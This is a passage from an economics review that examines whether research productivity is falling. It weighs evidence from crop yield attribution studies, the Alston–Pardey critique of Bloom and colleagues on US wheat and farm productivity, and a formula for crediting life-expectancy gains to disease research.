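Trials of this kind under favorable conditions found gains of 81 to 107 kilograms per hectare a year, or 0.60% to 0.83%. The Nebraska estimate is 24 kilograms, or 0.17%. Farm Progress' *Genetics vs management* reports that Iowa State University and the seed company Bayer tested 82 hybrids released from the early 1980s to the 2020s. They attributed about 86% of the yield increase to genetics and 14% to denser planting.

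The 86% and the 13% are shares of different totals. The Bayer total includes only gains from seed and planting density, while the Nebraska total also includes weather, fertilizer and other practices. Genetics accounts for 46% of the Nebraska gain when only seed (24 kilograms) and density (28 kilograms) are counted. This removes much of the gap between the two studies, but a large difference remains.

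Side-by-side trials probably overstate progress in yield potential. Breeders selected the old hybrids for the pests, climate and farming of their own time, so a trial today puts them at a disadvantage. Moser (2026), in *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated*, describes an attempt to measure this bias in 849 wheat varieties from four countries. Yields in the trials rose by about 73 kilograms per hectare for each later year of release, but only about half of that came from higher yield potential. The rest came from breeding that prevented losses by keeping varieties adapted to new conditions. Three of the researchers, including Patricio Grassini, also worked on the Nebraska study, so the two groups are not wholly independent.

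Rizzo and colleagues also point out that two of the maize trials are consistent with a much smaller gain, or none, among hybrids from the last 20 years of their series. This is more useful evidence of a slowdown than the gap between 13% and 86%, because it comes from comparing periods with the same method.

*Greater sensitivity to drought accompanies maize yield increase in the US Midwest* used field records from 1995 to 2012 and found that maize yields became more sensitive to drought as farmers planted more densely. Breeding can help with this problem. CSA News' *Maize bred for drought closes yield gap* (2022) reports trials of two generations of hybrids bred for drought tolerance. The hybrids yielded more than a control both with and without enough water, and lost less yield when water ran short.

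*Two decades of harnessing standing genetic variation for physiological traits*, a review of this work by Messina, Gho and colleagues, reports a yearly gain under drought of 75 kilograms per hectare, up from 62. This progress is included in national yields but is largely missing from the Nebraska calculation. However, drought tolerance cannot explain the whole disagreement, since the review also reports a yearly gain of 86 kilograms per hectare with sufficient water.

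### Why the split is partly arbitrary

Better seed and better farming practice often work only together. Cooper, Messina and colleagues, who worked for the seed company DuPont Pioneer, explain in *Predicting the future of plant breeding* (2014) that farmers could plant more densely because they had more nitrogen fertilizer, better machinery and hybrids that tolerated crowding. Old hybrids would have done badly at modern densities, and new hybrids would have yielded less than they could if planted at the old ones.

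Assefa, Carter and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Long Term Study Indicates Both Agronomic Optimal Plant Density*, provide the numbers to work this through. They fitted curves relating yield to planting density with 187,662 data points from North American trials between 1987 and 2016. The best density rose from about 75,000 to 93,000 plants per hectare, and the yield at the best density rose from 9.3 to 12.8 tonnes. Their curves imply roughly the following yields, in tonnes per hectare:

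| Period of hybrids | 75,000 plants | 93,000 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 2012–2016 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

Suppose the hybrids change first and the density second. Seed then adds 3.2 tonnes and density 0.3. If the density changes first, it reduces yields by 0.3 tonnes and seed adds 3.8. Both routes lead from 9.3 to 12.8 tonnes, but denser planting gets credit for a gain on one and blame for a loss on the other. (The difference between the rows also includes anything else that improved between the two periods, which doesn't affect the argument.)

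In general,

total gain = gain from new seed alone + gain from new practice alone + interaction

Here the first two terms are 3.2 and −0.3 tonnes, and the interaction is 0.6 tonnes. The interaction occurs only when farmers adopt both changes, and no experiment can determine how much of it is due to each. Assefa and colleagues put the contribution of density at 8.5% or 17% of the gain. The lower figure is the 0.3 tonnes that recent hybrids gain from denser planting, and the higher is the 0.6-tonne interaction.

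The same ambiguity affects the Nebraska result. Rizzo and colleagues counted the 28 kilograms from higher seeding rates as farming practice, though they acknowledge that tolerance of crowding is partly genetic. Counting all 28 kilograms as genetic instead would raise the genetic share from 13% to 28%.

A similar argument applies to the 50 kilograms from nitrogen. *Simultaneous gains in grain yield and nitrogen efficiency over 70 years* compared seven hybrids released between 1946 and 2015. Yields rose by 120 kilograms per hectare for each year of release with nitrogen fertilizer, but by only 50 kilograms without it. Crediting breeding with all of the gains from nitrogen and denser planting would bring the genetic share in Nebraska to 55%. That would be too generous to breeding, because farmers had to buy the fertilizer, but it shows how much the genetic share depends on how these gains are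 assigned.

The size of the interaction between seed and planting density varies between trials, but in the following two, most of the benefit of new seed did not depend on density. *Increasing plant density underpins greater root length density* found that new hybrids in Kentucky yielded 50% more than old ones at a modern density and 42% more at a historic one. *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* found a genetic gain of 101 kilograms per hectare a year in European hybrids, equal to 75% of the rise in farm yields, and the gain was similar at two densities.

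### Iowa, Italy and the Netherlands

The Nebraska figure for climate is high partly because the period is short. In crop simulations of Iowa maize, which is mostly rain-fed, climate accounts for about 10% of the yield trend from 1961 to 2017, but 26% for 1984–2013 and 31% for 1982–1998. Changes in climate mostly lowered yields in the earlier decades and raised them in the later ones, so these effects nearly cancelled out over the full period. The simulations include new hybrids under management, so they give no separate figure for genetics.

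In the Iowa simulations, the same rise in temperature reduced yield about six times as much under the farming conditions of 1991 as under those of 1961. Climate's contribution therefore depends on which year's hybrids and practices the model holds fixed.

In northern Italy, Rolando, Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Simultaneous changes in climate and management explain yield trends* that warming had reduced the yield potential of irrigated maize by 142 kilograms per hectare a year since 2001. Farm yields still rose by 54 kilograms a year, compared with 135 between 1970 and 1999. Subtracting the climate effect, as in Nebraska, would attribute a gain of 196 kilograms a year to technology. That is probably too high, because Italian farms yield 32% less than their potential and may not have suffered the full loss. But warming may have caused much of the slowdown in yield growth, so an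 economist who looked only at farm yields could underestimate technological progress.

In *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments*, Silva, Rijk and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of genetics to Dutch wheat yields directly and found that of farming practice by subtraction. They used official trials, in which new varieties continually replace older ones. A first regression separated the effect of each variety from that of each harvest year, which removed changes in weather and practice from the variety effects. A second regression related the variety effects to the year in which each variety entered the trials. They estimated the contribution of climate with a crop model, as in the Nebraska study.

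The table gives their results for 1994–2016 in kilograms per hectare per year. The last column shows how much they would have attributed to genetics by subtraction if they had assumed that farming practice contributed nothing.

| Region | Farm yields | Genetics, from trials | Climate, from model | Practice, by subtraction | Genetics, if practice were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | +52 | +74 | +45 | −67 | +7 |
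| Central | +45 | +84 | +60 | −99 | −15 |
| Southwest | −7 | +81 | +26 | −114 | −33 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that poor management kept farmers from getting the full benefit of better seed and weather. They suggest this happened because wheat is a low-value crop in the region, farmers plan their rotations around more profitable crops such as potatoes and other root crops, and environmental rules limit inputs. This is plausible, but the negative figures for practice are remainders, like the 24 kilograms for genetics in Nebraska, so they would also include any gain that breeders achieved in trial plots but that did not carry over to ordinary farms.

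The Dutch result matters for measuring research productivity because it shows that farm yields can stagnate while breeders keep making progress. In the southwest, a calculation based on farm yields would give a negative idea output, although varieties improved by 81 kilograms a year in the trials.

The survey *Climate, Agriculture and Food (2021)* describes work by Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues, who combined a statistical model of farm productivity with climate simulations with and without human emissions. They concluded that human-caused climate change had slowed global growth in agricultural productivity by about 20% between 1961 and 2020, a loss equal to about seven years of growth. If so, correcting for weather would raise the estimated contribution of technology worldwide, whereas it lowers the estimate for Nebraska.

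### What smoothing leaves in the data

The Hodrick–Prescott filter that Bloom and colleagues used handles single bad years well. In 1993, for example, severe floods left Iowa yields about 30% lower than in the years before. The filter spreads such a loss over the surrounding years, and good years don't make up for it, so the trend lies slightly below the yield in normal weather. If disasters are equally common throughout the period, this lowers the trend's level but has little effect on its growth.

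A climate trend that steadily improves the weather for decades adds a straight slope to the yields, and the filter removes none of it. If the weather moves in cycles, the share that stays in the trend depends on the length of the cycle. At the paper's smoothing setting, and away from the ends of the series, the trend keeps about 2% of a ten-year cycle, half of a 28-year cycle and 95% of a 60-year cycle. If a 14-year upswing like the one in Nebraska were followed by an equally long downswing, the two would form a 28-year cycle, and half of it would count as progress.

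### Correcting research productivity

To correct the measured fall in research productivity for weather and farming practice, one needs the genetic share of yield growth at the start and at the end of the period:

corrected fall = measured fall × (genetic share at start ÷ genetic share at end)

If genetics accounts for a constant share of yield growth, the correction lowers research productivity by the same proportion every year and doesn't change its rate of decline. If the share is half, for example, research productivity is half as high in every year.

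However, the constant share does affect β if the difficulty of further progress depends on how far the seed itself has improved. Seed improves half as fast as yields, but research productivity falls at the same rate by either measure, so β doubles and the returns parameter r halves.

If weather adds a constant amount to yield growth, its share of that growth rises as growth slows. On the straight-line trend for US corn, yield growth slowed from 2.2% a year in 1969 to 1.2% in 2009, a factor of 1.8. If weather added 0.5 percentage points throughout, the rest of the growth slowed from 1.7% to 0.7%, a factor of 2.4. Correcting for weather would therefore make the fall in research productivity about a third larger.

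The correction is largest when the genetic share itself changes. If that share fell from 50% to the 13% found in Nebraska, for example, the measured fall in research productivity would have to be multiplied by 50 ÷ 13, or 3.8. For corn, the 52-fold fall on the narrow count of research would become a 200-fold fall, and the yearly decline would increase from 9.9% to 13.3%. The narrow count is the right one here because the main objection to counting only seed research no longer applies once the gains from pesticides and other farm inputs are removed from output.

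The starting value of 50% is a reasonable guess for the earlier decades. Tollenaar and Lee cite side-by-side studies of maize from the 1920s to the 1980s that attributed 40% to 60% of the yield improvement to genetics, and the USDA Economic Research Service cites studies that put the share at 50% or more for corn, soybeans and wheat. But these figures and the 13% come from different methods, which may explain part of the apparent drop. The multiplier is also very sensitive to errors in the Nebraska remainder. It would be about 2 if the end share were 22%, and about 12 if it were 4%.

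Using side-by-side trials for both periods can reverse the correction. If the genetic share rose from 50% to the 75% found in the European trials, the 52-fold fall would shrink to 35-fold. For the United States, the climate evidence suggests a steeper fall, since Iowa's weather went from hurting yields to helping them. The breeding evidence is too mixed to support a particular multiplier.

None of these corrections would make research productivity in corn constant. If genetics accounted for 50% of yield growth at the start, even attributing all of the later growth to genetics would only halve the measured fall, to 26-fold. Productivity could have stayed constant only if a worsening climate or worse farming had hidden most of the breeders' later progress. That may have happened with Dutch wheat, but in Nebraska both climate and farming practice added to yields.

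## US wheat breeding: time lags and the dispute over falling productivity

Research takes years to reach farmers' fields, and a new crop variety does not stay useful forever. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey argue that Bloom and his co-authors went wrong by neglecting both facts. Using wheat as their main example, Alston and Pardey find no persistent long-run decline in research productivity. Theirs is the most detailed challenge to the farm evidence, but the disagreement comes more from what each side counts as output and research effort than from time lags.

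### The calculation in dispute

Besides the four crops, Bloom and colleagues applied their method to US agriculture as a whole. For output, they used farm TFP, which covers all crops and livestock. They divided its smoothed growth over the next five years by the effective number of researchers in all public and private farm research.

Between 1970 and 2007, research productivity fell by about 3.7% a year, or roughly fourfold overall. TFP grew by about 1.7% a year, so β is about 2.2, which is lower than most of the crop estimates. Measured against global instead of US farm research, productivity fell by about 5.5% a year from 1980 to 2010, and β was about 3.3. The choice of wage matters more here than for chips. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues report that productivity measured against US research fell by 2.7% a year if skilled wages grew one percentage point faster, and by 2.4% if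 they use GDP per person instead.

Alston and Pardey accept that growth per unit of research has fallen. In their own data for the whole US economy, it fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the 41-fold drop that Bloom and colleagues found. They object to calling this ratio research productivity, because growth in any year depends on research from many earlier years, and because some of today's research only replaces knowledge that is losing its value. They would have "much less quarrel" with a paper limited to the question of whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve.

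(They also object that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in the whole economy with a stock of capital instead of annual spending. This looks like a misreading. The series is gross investment, which is an annual flow.)

A delay between research and its effect on yields cannot by itself explain falling research productivity. If research effort grows by 4% every year, then effort twenty years earlier also grew by 4% a year. Dividing by the earlier figure changes the level of research productivity but not its rate of decline. A delay affects that rate only when the growth of research speeds up or slows down, as it did in US agriculture. According to *Research, Productivity, and Output Growth in U.S. Agriculture* (Fuglie, Clancy and colleagues, 2017), public research spending rose rapidly through most of the 20th century, and its growth slowed after about 1980.

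### Knowledge stocks and lag patterns

Agricultural economists usually relate productivity to a knowledge stock, a weighted sum of past research spending:

K(t) = w₀ × R(t) + w₁ × R(t − 1) + w₂ × R(t − 2) + …

TFP(t) = constant × K(t)^η

R is research spending in a year, and each w is the weight on research of a given age. The weights start near zero because projects take time and farmers adopt new technology gradually. They rise as adoption spreads, then fall as pests adapt, the climate changes or better technology appears. The exponent η (eta) is an elasticity, so a 1% larger stock raises productivity by about η%.

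Two lag patterns dominate the farm literature. Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson introduced a 35-year trapezoid in 1993, in which the weights rise, stay level for some years and then decline to zero. Alston and three co-authors introduced a 50-year gamma curve in 2011, which is a smooth hump:

weight after n years ∝ (n + 1)^a × b^n

The first part grows with n and the second shrinks. In the version that Alston and Pardey apply to wheat, a is 3 and b is 0.8. The weight peaks about 12 years after the spending. It falls to 44% of its peak by 25 years after the spending and to 6% by 40 years. Other 50-year curves peak after about two decades.

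Alston and Pardey worked with Shanchao Wang to test how well public research spending explains US farm productivity under different lag patterns. The table shows some of the results that Alston and Pardey report. The time trend is growth not explained by research or the other variables in the regression. A lower error means a closer fit.

| Lag pattern | Elasticity η | Time trend, per year | Sum of squared errors |
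|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (preferred) | 0.31 | 0.8% | 0.074 |
| Trapezoid | 0.30 | 0.9% | 0.073 |
| Immediate effect, then 10% lost each year | 0.23 | 1.3% | 0.077 |
| Immediate effect, then 15% lost each year | 0.21 | 1.3% | 0.078 |
| Immediate effect, nothing lost | −0.12 | 2.3% | 0.100 |

The data barely distinguish the first four patterns. Economists who study industrial research mostly use the 15% pattern, but it makes little sense for plant breeding, where a new variety can take a decade or more to develop. Alston and Pardey therefore acknowledge that they choose among the patterns largely based on what they know about breeding and adoption.

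They treat the failure of the last pattern as strong evidence against Bloom and colleagues. But that regression tests whether each unit of research adds a constant percentage to productivity, the hypothesis that Bloom and colleagues set out to test and also rejected.

The preferred pattern resembles the diminishing-returns model that Bloom and colleagues favor, but uses the knowledge stock instead of cumulative research and η instead of 1/β. An elasticity of 0.31 corresponds to a β of 3.3, which means steeper diminishing returns than the β of 2.2 for US agriculture. The comparison is rough because the regression omits private research and its time trend absorbs some of the growth. Even so, the critics' own estimate implies that doubling the knowledge stock raises farm productivity by only 24%.

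Knowledge-stock models are also badly suited to detecting a decline in research productivity. They normally hold the weights fixed, so a dollar of research adds as much to the stock in 2010 as it did in 1950. Alston and Pardey acknowledge that this assumes constant research productivity, in their sense of the term.

### Why constant research ends in zero growth

If every weight eventually falls to zero, a constant research budget cannot keep productivity growing. For example, suppose scientists do 10 units of research every decade, starting in decade 1. Each decade's research contributes nothing to the stock at first, 10 units after one decade, 20 after two, 10 after three and nothing after that. The last column shows what would happen if knowledge never became obsolete and the contribution stayed at 20.

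| Decade | Stock with obsolescence | Stock without obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 70 |
| 6 | 40 | 90 |

In decade 5, research from decades 3 and 4 contributes 20 units more than it did in decade 4, and research from decades 1 and 2 contributes 20 units less. The scientists are as good as ever, but all of their work now goes into maintenance research, which replaces what is being lost.

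Doubling the research from decade 6 onward would raise the stock to 50, 70 and then 80, where it would level off again. With an elasticity of 0.31, farm productivity would end up 24% higher and stay there.

Without obsolescence, the stock gains 20 units every decade, but its percentage growth still slows, from 40% between decades 4 and 5 to 29% between decades 5 and 6. Constant research does not produce constant percentage growth in either column. In Alston and Pardey's model, productivity can keep growing at a steady rate only if research spending keeps growing. If spending rises by 5% a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and productivity grows by about 1.5% a year.

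Bloom and colleagues would describe this as ideas getting harder to find, while Alston and Pardey describe it as constant research productivity combined with knowledge that loses value over time. Clancy similarly found considerable agreement about what the data show in the wider debate, even though the debate is intense.

The model makes the strong assumption that all knowledge wears out. Farmers drop a variety when a better one appears, but breeders commonly use older varieties as parents of newer ones, so much of the earlier gain survives. Without further research, yields would fall only where pests, diseases or the climate had changed. Taken literally, the model implies that farm productivity would drop to zero 50 years after the last research project. It may work well enough while spending stays near its historical path, but it probably overstates how much research farming needs to maintain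 its productivity. Fuglie and colleagues note that some discoveries could remain relevant for a century or more. They also describe a statistical analysis which found that earlier work had severely underestimated the uncertainty in these knowledge stocks.

### Counting wheat varieties

Alston and Pardey count new wheat varieties as direct evidence on breeders. They use data that Yuan Chai, Pardey and Kevin Silverstein compiled on the area planted to each variety from 1919 to 2019 in 16 states, which grew 89% of US wheat at the end of that period. The data include varieties that covered more than 0.1% of a state's wheat area. Alston and Pardey treat a variety as new during its first three years in use and divide the number of new varieties by three to get a yearly average.

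| Period | New wheat varieties per year |
|---|---|
| 1920s | about 4 |
| Mid-1950s | about 8 |
| Mid-1980s | about 24 to 32 |
| 1985–2004 | 20 to 30 |
| Mid-2010s | about 70 |

Farmers also switched to newer varieties faster. The average age of the varieties in use, weighted by area, fell from 36 years in 1919 to 16 in 1960 and 9 in 2019. The number of applications for plant variety protection, a limited form of patent that Congress created in 1970, followed a similar path to the variety count.

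Alston and Pardey compare these outputs with three measures of breeding research since 1970:

- Scientist-years, meaning one scientist working for one year, fluctuated around 200 a year with little trend.
- Annual spending in 2019 prices rose from under $100 million in the early 1970s to around $135 million in the later 2010s, after a peak of $189 million in 2012.
- The knowledge stock rose from about $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017.

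The stock grew fastest because it still reflected the very low spending of the decades before 1970. Alston and Pardey consider this stock the best of the three. New varieties per dollar of stock declined until the early 1990s, stayed flat until about 2000 and then rose. Protection applications per dollar of stock were flat until the early 1990s and then rose.

Breeders' productivity looks even better when measured against the other two inputs. Two hundred scientists produced roughly one new variety a year for every seven scientists in the mid-1980s, and one for every three by the mid-2010s. By these measures, research productivity in wheat breeding has not fallen for 20 to 30 years.

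### What a new variety is worth

Breeders got much better at producing new varieties, but counting varieties treats one that raises yields by 10% the same as one that merely matches its predecessor. National wheat yields rose only linearly over the century, by an average of 1.03% a year. If yields gained the same number of bushels each year while the number of new varieties rose from 4 to 70, the gain per new variety fell about 17-fold.

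Each variety also covers less land. The United States had 0.8 varieties per million acres of wheat in 1919 and 9.1 in 2019, so the average area per variety fell from 1.25 million acres to about 110,000. Alston and Pardey see this diversity as an achievement, because varieties bred for local soils and climates do better there. That is a good point, but the yield data already include any yield gains from local adaptation. The same improvement per acre is also worth less in total on 110,000 acres than on a million.

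Legal protection may also have inflated the count, since it gives seed companies a reason to release and register more varieties. But relabeling can't be the whole explanation. Chai and his co-authors used genetic relationships to estimate how many effectively distinct varieties farmers were growing, and that number trended upward too.

Patents show a similar pattern. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, the study of US firms mentioned earlier, found that patents per unit of research have risen even though US productivity growth has been relatively flat. It also found a fairly steady relationship between a firm's patent growth and its growth in output per worker, while Alston and Pardey report no comparable link between new wheat varieties and yields. The case for treating patents as useful ideas is therefore somewhat stronger than the case for treating wheat varieties that way.

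### Two incompatible counts of wheat research

The gap between the two sides' figures for research effort may matter more than the lags. In the four-crop table, wheat research rose 6.1-fold on the narrow count, while Alston and Pardey's count of wheat-breeding scientists hardly rose.

If their count is right, the Bloom method itself gives a much smaller fall in research productivity than the working paper's 11.7-fold. With a constant number of scientists and a steady yearly gain in bushels, the gain per scientist would be constant in bushels. Measured in percentages, it would have fallen only as much as yields rose, about 1.4-fold over the forty years.

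Neither count is based on good data for private companies. Alston and Pardey assume that wheat's share of private farm research follows its share of the value of farm output. They also assume that breeding makes up the same share of private wheat research as it did of public wheat research between 1970 and 1990, and that companies spend as much per scientist as public institutions do. If companies moved money from other work into breeding after 1990, this method would miss the change. Bloom and colleagues relied heavily on interpolation to divide private seed research among crops. The true growth of wheat breeding could lie anywhere between the two counts, so wheat is weak evidence for either side.

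Alston and Pardey's preferred input, a knowledge stock, makes the decline in research productivity steeper when yields are the output. The stock rose 4.8-fold while the yearly gain in bushels held steady, so the gain per dollar of stock fell 4.8-fold. Accounting for the lags therefore strengthens the case for falling productivity here, because it includes the rapid growth of research before 1970.

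A knowledge stock should arguably explain the level of yields rather than their yearly gain, but using the level gives a similar answer. If wheat yields rose about 1.5-fold while the stock rose 4.8-fold, the elasticity is about 0.26 and β is about 4, in the middle of the range of 1.9 to 6.8 from the Bloom data. However, this estimate attributes all of the growth in yields to breeding and leaves out the losses that breeding prevented.

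### Losses that breeders prevented

The best reason to distrust yield data is that they don't show the losses breeders prevent. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode studied US wheat before 1940, when farmers were moving the crop north and west into harsher climates while pests and diseases evolved. Farmers needed a continuing stream of new varieties just to keep yields level, which Olmstead and Rhode called the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. An economist looking only at yields would have concluded that breeders were achieving little.

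Alston and Pardey (2020), in *Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture*, cite a 1986 survey of 744 agricultural scientists that put maintenance at around a third of production-oriented farm research. But a constant share would not explain a decline in research productivity; the losses that maintenance prevents would have to grow.

How much they would have to grow depends on which count of research is right. The full output of wheat research is

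research output = yield growth + yearly losses prevented

Suppose yield growth slowed from 1.2% a year to 0.6%, roughly as in the Bloom data, and that research initially prevented losses of 0.5% a year. For research productivity to have stayed constant, total output must have grown as fast as research effort:

| Measure of wheat research | Rise in effort | Losses research must prevent by the end, per year |
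|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, narrow | 6.1-fold | 9.8% |
| Bloom and colleagues, broad | 2.0-fold | 2.8% |
| Alston and Pardey, scientist-years | None | 1.1% |

Losses of nearly 10% a year are hard to believe because they would halve wheat yields in about seven years if research stopped, but losses of 1.1% are quite plausible. The trials of 849 wheat varieties discussed earlier suggest that about half the apparent gain from breeding came from keeping varieties adapted to new conditions. So this maintenance could explain the whole decline if the number of wheat breeders stayed flat, but only a small part if breeding research grew sixfold.

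A warming climate should increase the need for maintenance research. A 2025 study by Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues, described in Botany One's *America's Agricultural Research Gamble*, estimates that US farm productivity could fall by 8% to 13% by 2050 without more research funding. Research that kept productivity level would prevent that loss, but a measure based on TFP growth would show no benefit from it.

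### Returns as high as ever

Alston and Pardey's last piece of evidence is the rate of return on farm research. Xudong Rao, Terrance Hurley and Pardey (2019) collected 3,426 estimates from 492 studies published since 1958 and concluded that returns appear "as high as ever". The 2020 paper puts the median ratio of benefits to costs at around 12 to 1.

These findings strongly support funding farm research, but they don't contradict Bloom and colleagues. A rate of return compares the dollar value of the benefits with the cost, and the value of a 1% improvement grows with the size of the industry. In a sector that produces $200 billion a year, a 1% gain is worth $2 billion a year. If the sector doubles, the same gain is worth $4 billion a year. If achieving that gain also takes twice as many researchers, at the same real cost each, the rate of return is unchanged, but research productivity as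 Bloom and colleagues define it has halved.

High returns may also mean that governments spend too little on research. Unfunded projects would then be nearly as valuable as funded ones, whether or not each percentage point of growth takes more researchers than it used to.

Fuglie and colleagues reviewed seven recent studies of public farm research in the United States and found estimated annual returns ranging from 17% to 67%. Much of the spread probably comes from two choices of method. Studies that assume benefits peak after about two decades get lower returns than those that assume a decade or less, because later benefits count for less. Studies that include all agricultural research, rather than only work aimed directly at farm production, have costs up to 30% higher for the same benefits. Because the estimates depend so much on method, a moderate decline in returns over time would be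 difficult to detect.

### Has farm productivity slowed?

The dispute over US farming as a whole also covers how fast productivity has grown. The 2020 paper reports that US farm productivity grew by about 2% a year from 1950 to 1990 and by about 1% a year since. If so, research productivity would have halved even if the amount of research had stayed the same.

The US Department of Agriculture's series shows average TFP growth of 1.47% a year from 1948 to 2013 and no statistically significant slowdown. It differs from the series that Alston and Pardey use mainly in its figures for farm machinery in the 1980s. The department estimates capital from spending on equipment and lets the cost of capital move with interest rates, and its figures show a sharp fall in machinery between 1981 and 2001. Alston and Pardey's series estimates capital from counts of machines and fixes the real interest rate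 at 4%. Counting more machinery raises measured input, which lowers measured growth in output per unit of input.

Fuglie and colleagues question the fixed interest rate, as did an external review they cite. All four researchers worked for the agency that produces the rival series, so neither side is neutral. Still, their account suggests that the slowdown is much less certain than the growth in research.

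Estimates of research productivity are even less reliable over short periods, because bad weather and policy changes have moved measured TFP by between −13% and +17% in a single year. Wang, Ball and colleagues report in *Productivity growth still the major driver in growing U.S. agricultural output* that growth averaged 1.46% a year in 1990–2000, 0.6% in 2000–2007 and 1.45% in 2007–2013. An economist who ended the calculation in 2000–2007 would get less than half the research productivity of one who ended it in 2007–2013.

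More recent evidence leans toward slow growth, at least globally. In 2017, Fuglie and colleagues cited studies showing that farm TFP growth had accelerated worldwide, mainly in developing countries, but the GAP Initiative's *2025 GAP Report* describes it as having stagnated. For the United States, Agri Marketing's *Main Source of U.S. Agricultural Output Growth Is Productivity Improvement* gives official figures showing that output grew by an average of 1.46% a year from 1948 to 2021, with TFP as the largest contributor. This 73-year average is weak evidence about growth in the last ten years.

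### Less research as a rival explanation

If farm productivity has slowed, the cause may be too little research rather than less productive research. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2021) examines this explanation and two others. One is that a wave of major inventions ended, and the other is that a one-time shift to fewer, larger farms was largely complete by 1980.

Pardey, Alston and five colleagues made the case about funding in *Nature* in 2025. According to the GEMS Informatics Center, which Pardey directs, world spending on food and farm research, adjusted for inflation, rose from $38 billion in 1980 to $110 billion in 2021. Coffey (2026), in *Global agrifood R&D slowdown and the case for doubling investment*, gives the growth rates from the *Nature* article as 2.7% a year from 1980 to 2015 and 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2021.

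US public funding for agricultural research was about a third lower in 2019 than at its peak in 2002, Plastina and Townsend report in *World Spending on Agricultural Research and Development*. In CFANS's *Why you should care about ag R&D*, Pardey says that government funding for farm research at land-grant universities is back to its 1976 level after adjusting for inflation. Private companies made up for much of the loss for a time. By 2013 they were spending nearly $2 billion a year more on agricultural research than the public sector, though Pardey reports that private spending has also declined recently.

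Research benefits peak 12 to 20 years after the spending, so the global slowdown in spending after 2015 will have its main effect between the late 2020s and the late 2030s. It can't explain a US productivity slowdown that began around 1990. The slowdown in US public funding after 1980 is a more plausible explanation, especially if the lag is closer to 12 years.

Slower funding growth also does not explain why the ratio of yield growth to research fell. Worldwide research spending was still rising, though more slowly. If research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, had stayed constant, yield growth should have sped up.

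The funding explanation relies on the same mechanism as the model with diminishing returns, in which productivity grows steadily only while research does. With the β of 3.3 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for global farm research, cutting research growth from 2.7% to 1.9% a year would eventually lower productivity growth from about 0.8% to 0.6% a year. Alston and Pardey's elasticity of 0.31 gives the same two productivity growth rates.

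The *Nature* article also accepts that biological limits rule out exponential growth. According to Coffey's summary, raising world wheat yields by 50% took 12 years in the 1960s and takes 31 years today. Constant annual gains in kilograms per hectare would lengthen the time by the same amount once yields reached 2.6 times their 1960s level, so these figures alone don't show that wheat research has become less productive in absolute terms.

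## Life expectancy: measuring medical progress in years of life

Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life gained instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade. From 1950 until about 2010, US life expectancy rose by about 1.8 years per decade at birth and by 0.9 years at age 65.

US life expectancy at birth had risen faster in the first half of the century, by about 3.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues still consider a straight line appropriate because they see no slowdown after 1950, and because Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that record female life expectancy had risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. The record is the life expectancy of women in whichever country has the highest at the time.

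Measuring medical progress in years of life changes the hypothesis. If research productivity in medicine is constant, a constant number of researchers should add the same number of years to life expectancy each decade.

Expressing gains in life expectancy in years rather than percentages has little effect on the measured fall in research productivity. Forty years of gains at the postwar rate add about 7 years to a life expectancy of around 70, so the same number of years gained annually shrinks by only about a tenth as a percentage of life expectancy. Corn yields rose about 1.7-fold over a similar period, so the choice between percentages and bushels mattered more.

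### The formula for years of life saved

To credit gains to research on a single disease, Bloom and colleagues start with a simple model. Suppose people face the same risk of death every year, whatever their age. Life expectancy is then one divided by that risk, so a yearly risk of 2% gives a life expectancy of 50 years. If δ₁ (delta) is the risk of dying from the disease and δ₂ is the risk from everything else,

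life expectancy = 1 ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂)

Differentiating with respect to δ₁ gives the effect of a small fall in the disease's death rate:

years gained per person = [δ₁ ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂)] × [1 ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂)] × percentage fall in δ₁

The first term is the disease's share of all deaths. The second is the number of years that a person loses by dying of it. In words,

years gained per person = share of deaths × years lost per death × percentage fall in the death rate

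For example, suppose a disease causes 25% of deaths, each person who dies of it loses 20 years of life, and its death rate falls by 2%. The gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years per person, or about five weeks. Among 1,000 people, that saves 100 years of life.

The assumption of a constant risk is badly wrong if taken literally, because it implies that an 80-year-old can expect to live as many more years as a newborn. The official *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts life expectancy at 79.0 years at birth, 19.7 at age 65 and 9.4 at age 80. The 20 years in the example would therefore suit a disease that kills people at about 65.

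Fortunately, the formula mostly survives without this assumption. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2003), in *Decomposing Change in Life Expectancy*, proved a version that allows any number of causes of death, with risks that vary by age:

years gained per person = share of deaths × (average percentage fall × average years lost + covariance)

The covariance depends on which ages benefit most. Suppose half of a disease's victims die at 40, when Americans have 41.0 years left on average, and half at 80, when they have 9.4. The average loss is 25.2 years. If the death rate falls by 2% at both ages, the gain is 0.50 years multiplied by the disease's share of deaths. If it instead falls by 4% at one age and not at all at the other, the average fall is still 2%, but the 0.50 becomes 0.82 if the 40-year-olds benefit and 0.19 if the 80-year-olds do.

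Bloom and colleagues leave out the covariance, noting that it is small in many of Vaupel and Canudas Romo's calculations. It is not small for cancer in Japan between 1980 and 1990. On average, Japanese cancer death rates rose by about 0.1% a year, so the three-term formula gives a loss of 3 years of life per 1,000 people each year. But death rates fell at younger ages, where each death takes away more years of life. Including the covariance turns the loss into a gain of 15 years per 1,000. For heart disease, the covariance added only about an eighth to the result.

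The formula also assumes that causes of death are independent. If people saved from a heart attack are frailer than average, they will die of something else sooner than the life table predicts, so the formula overstates the gain.

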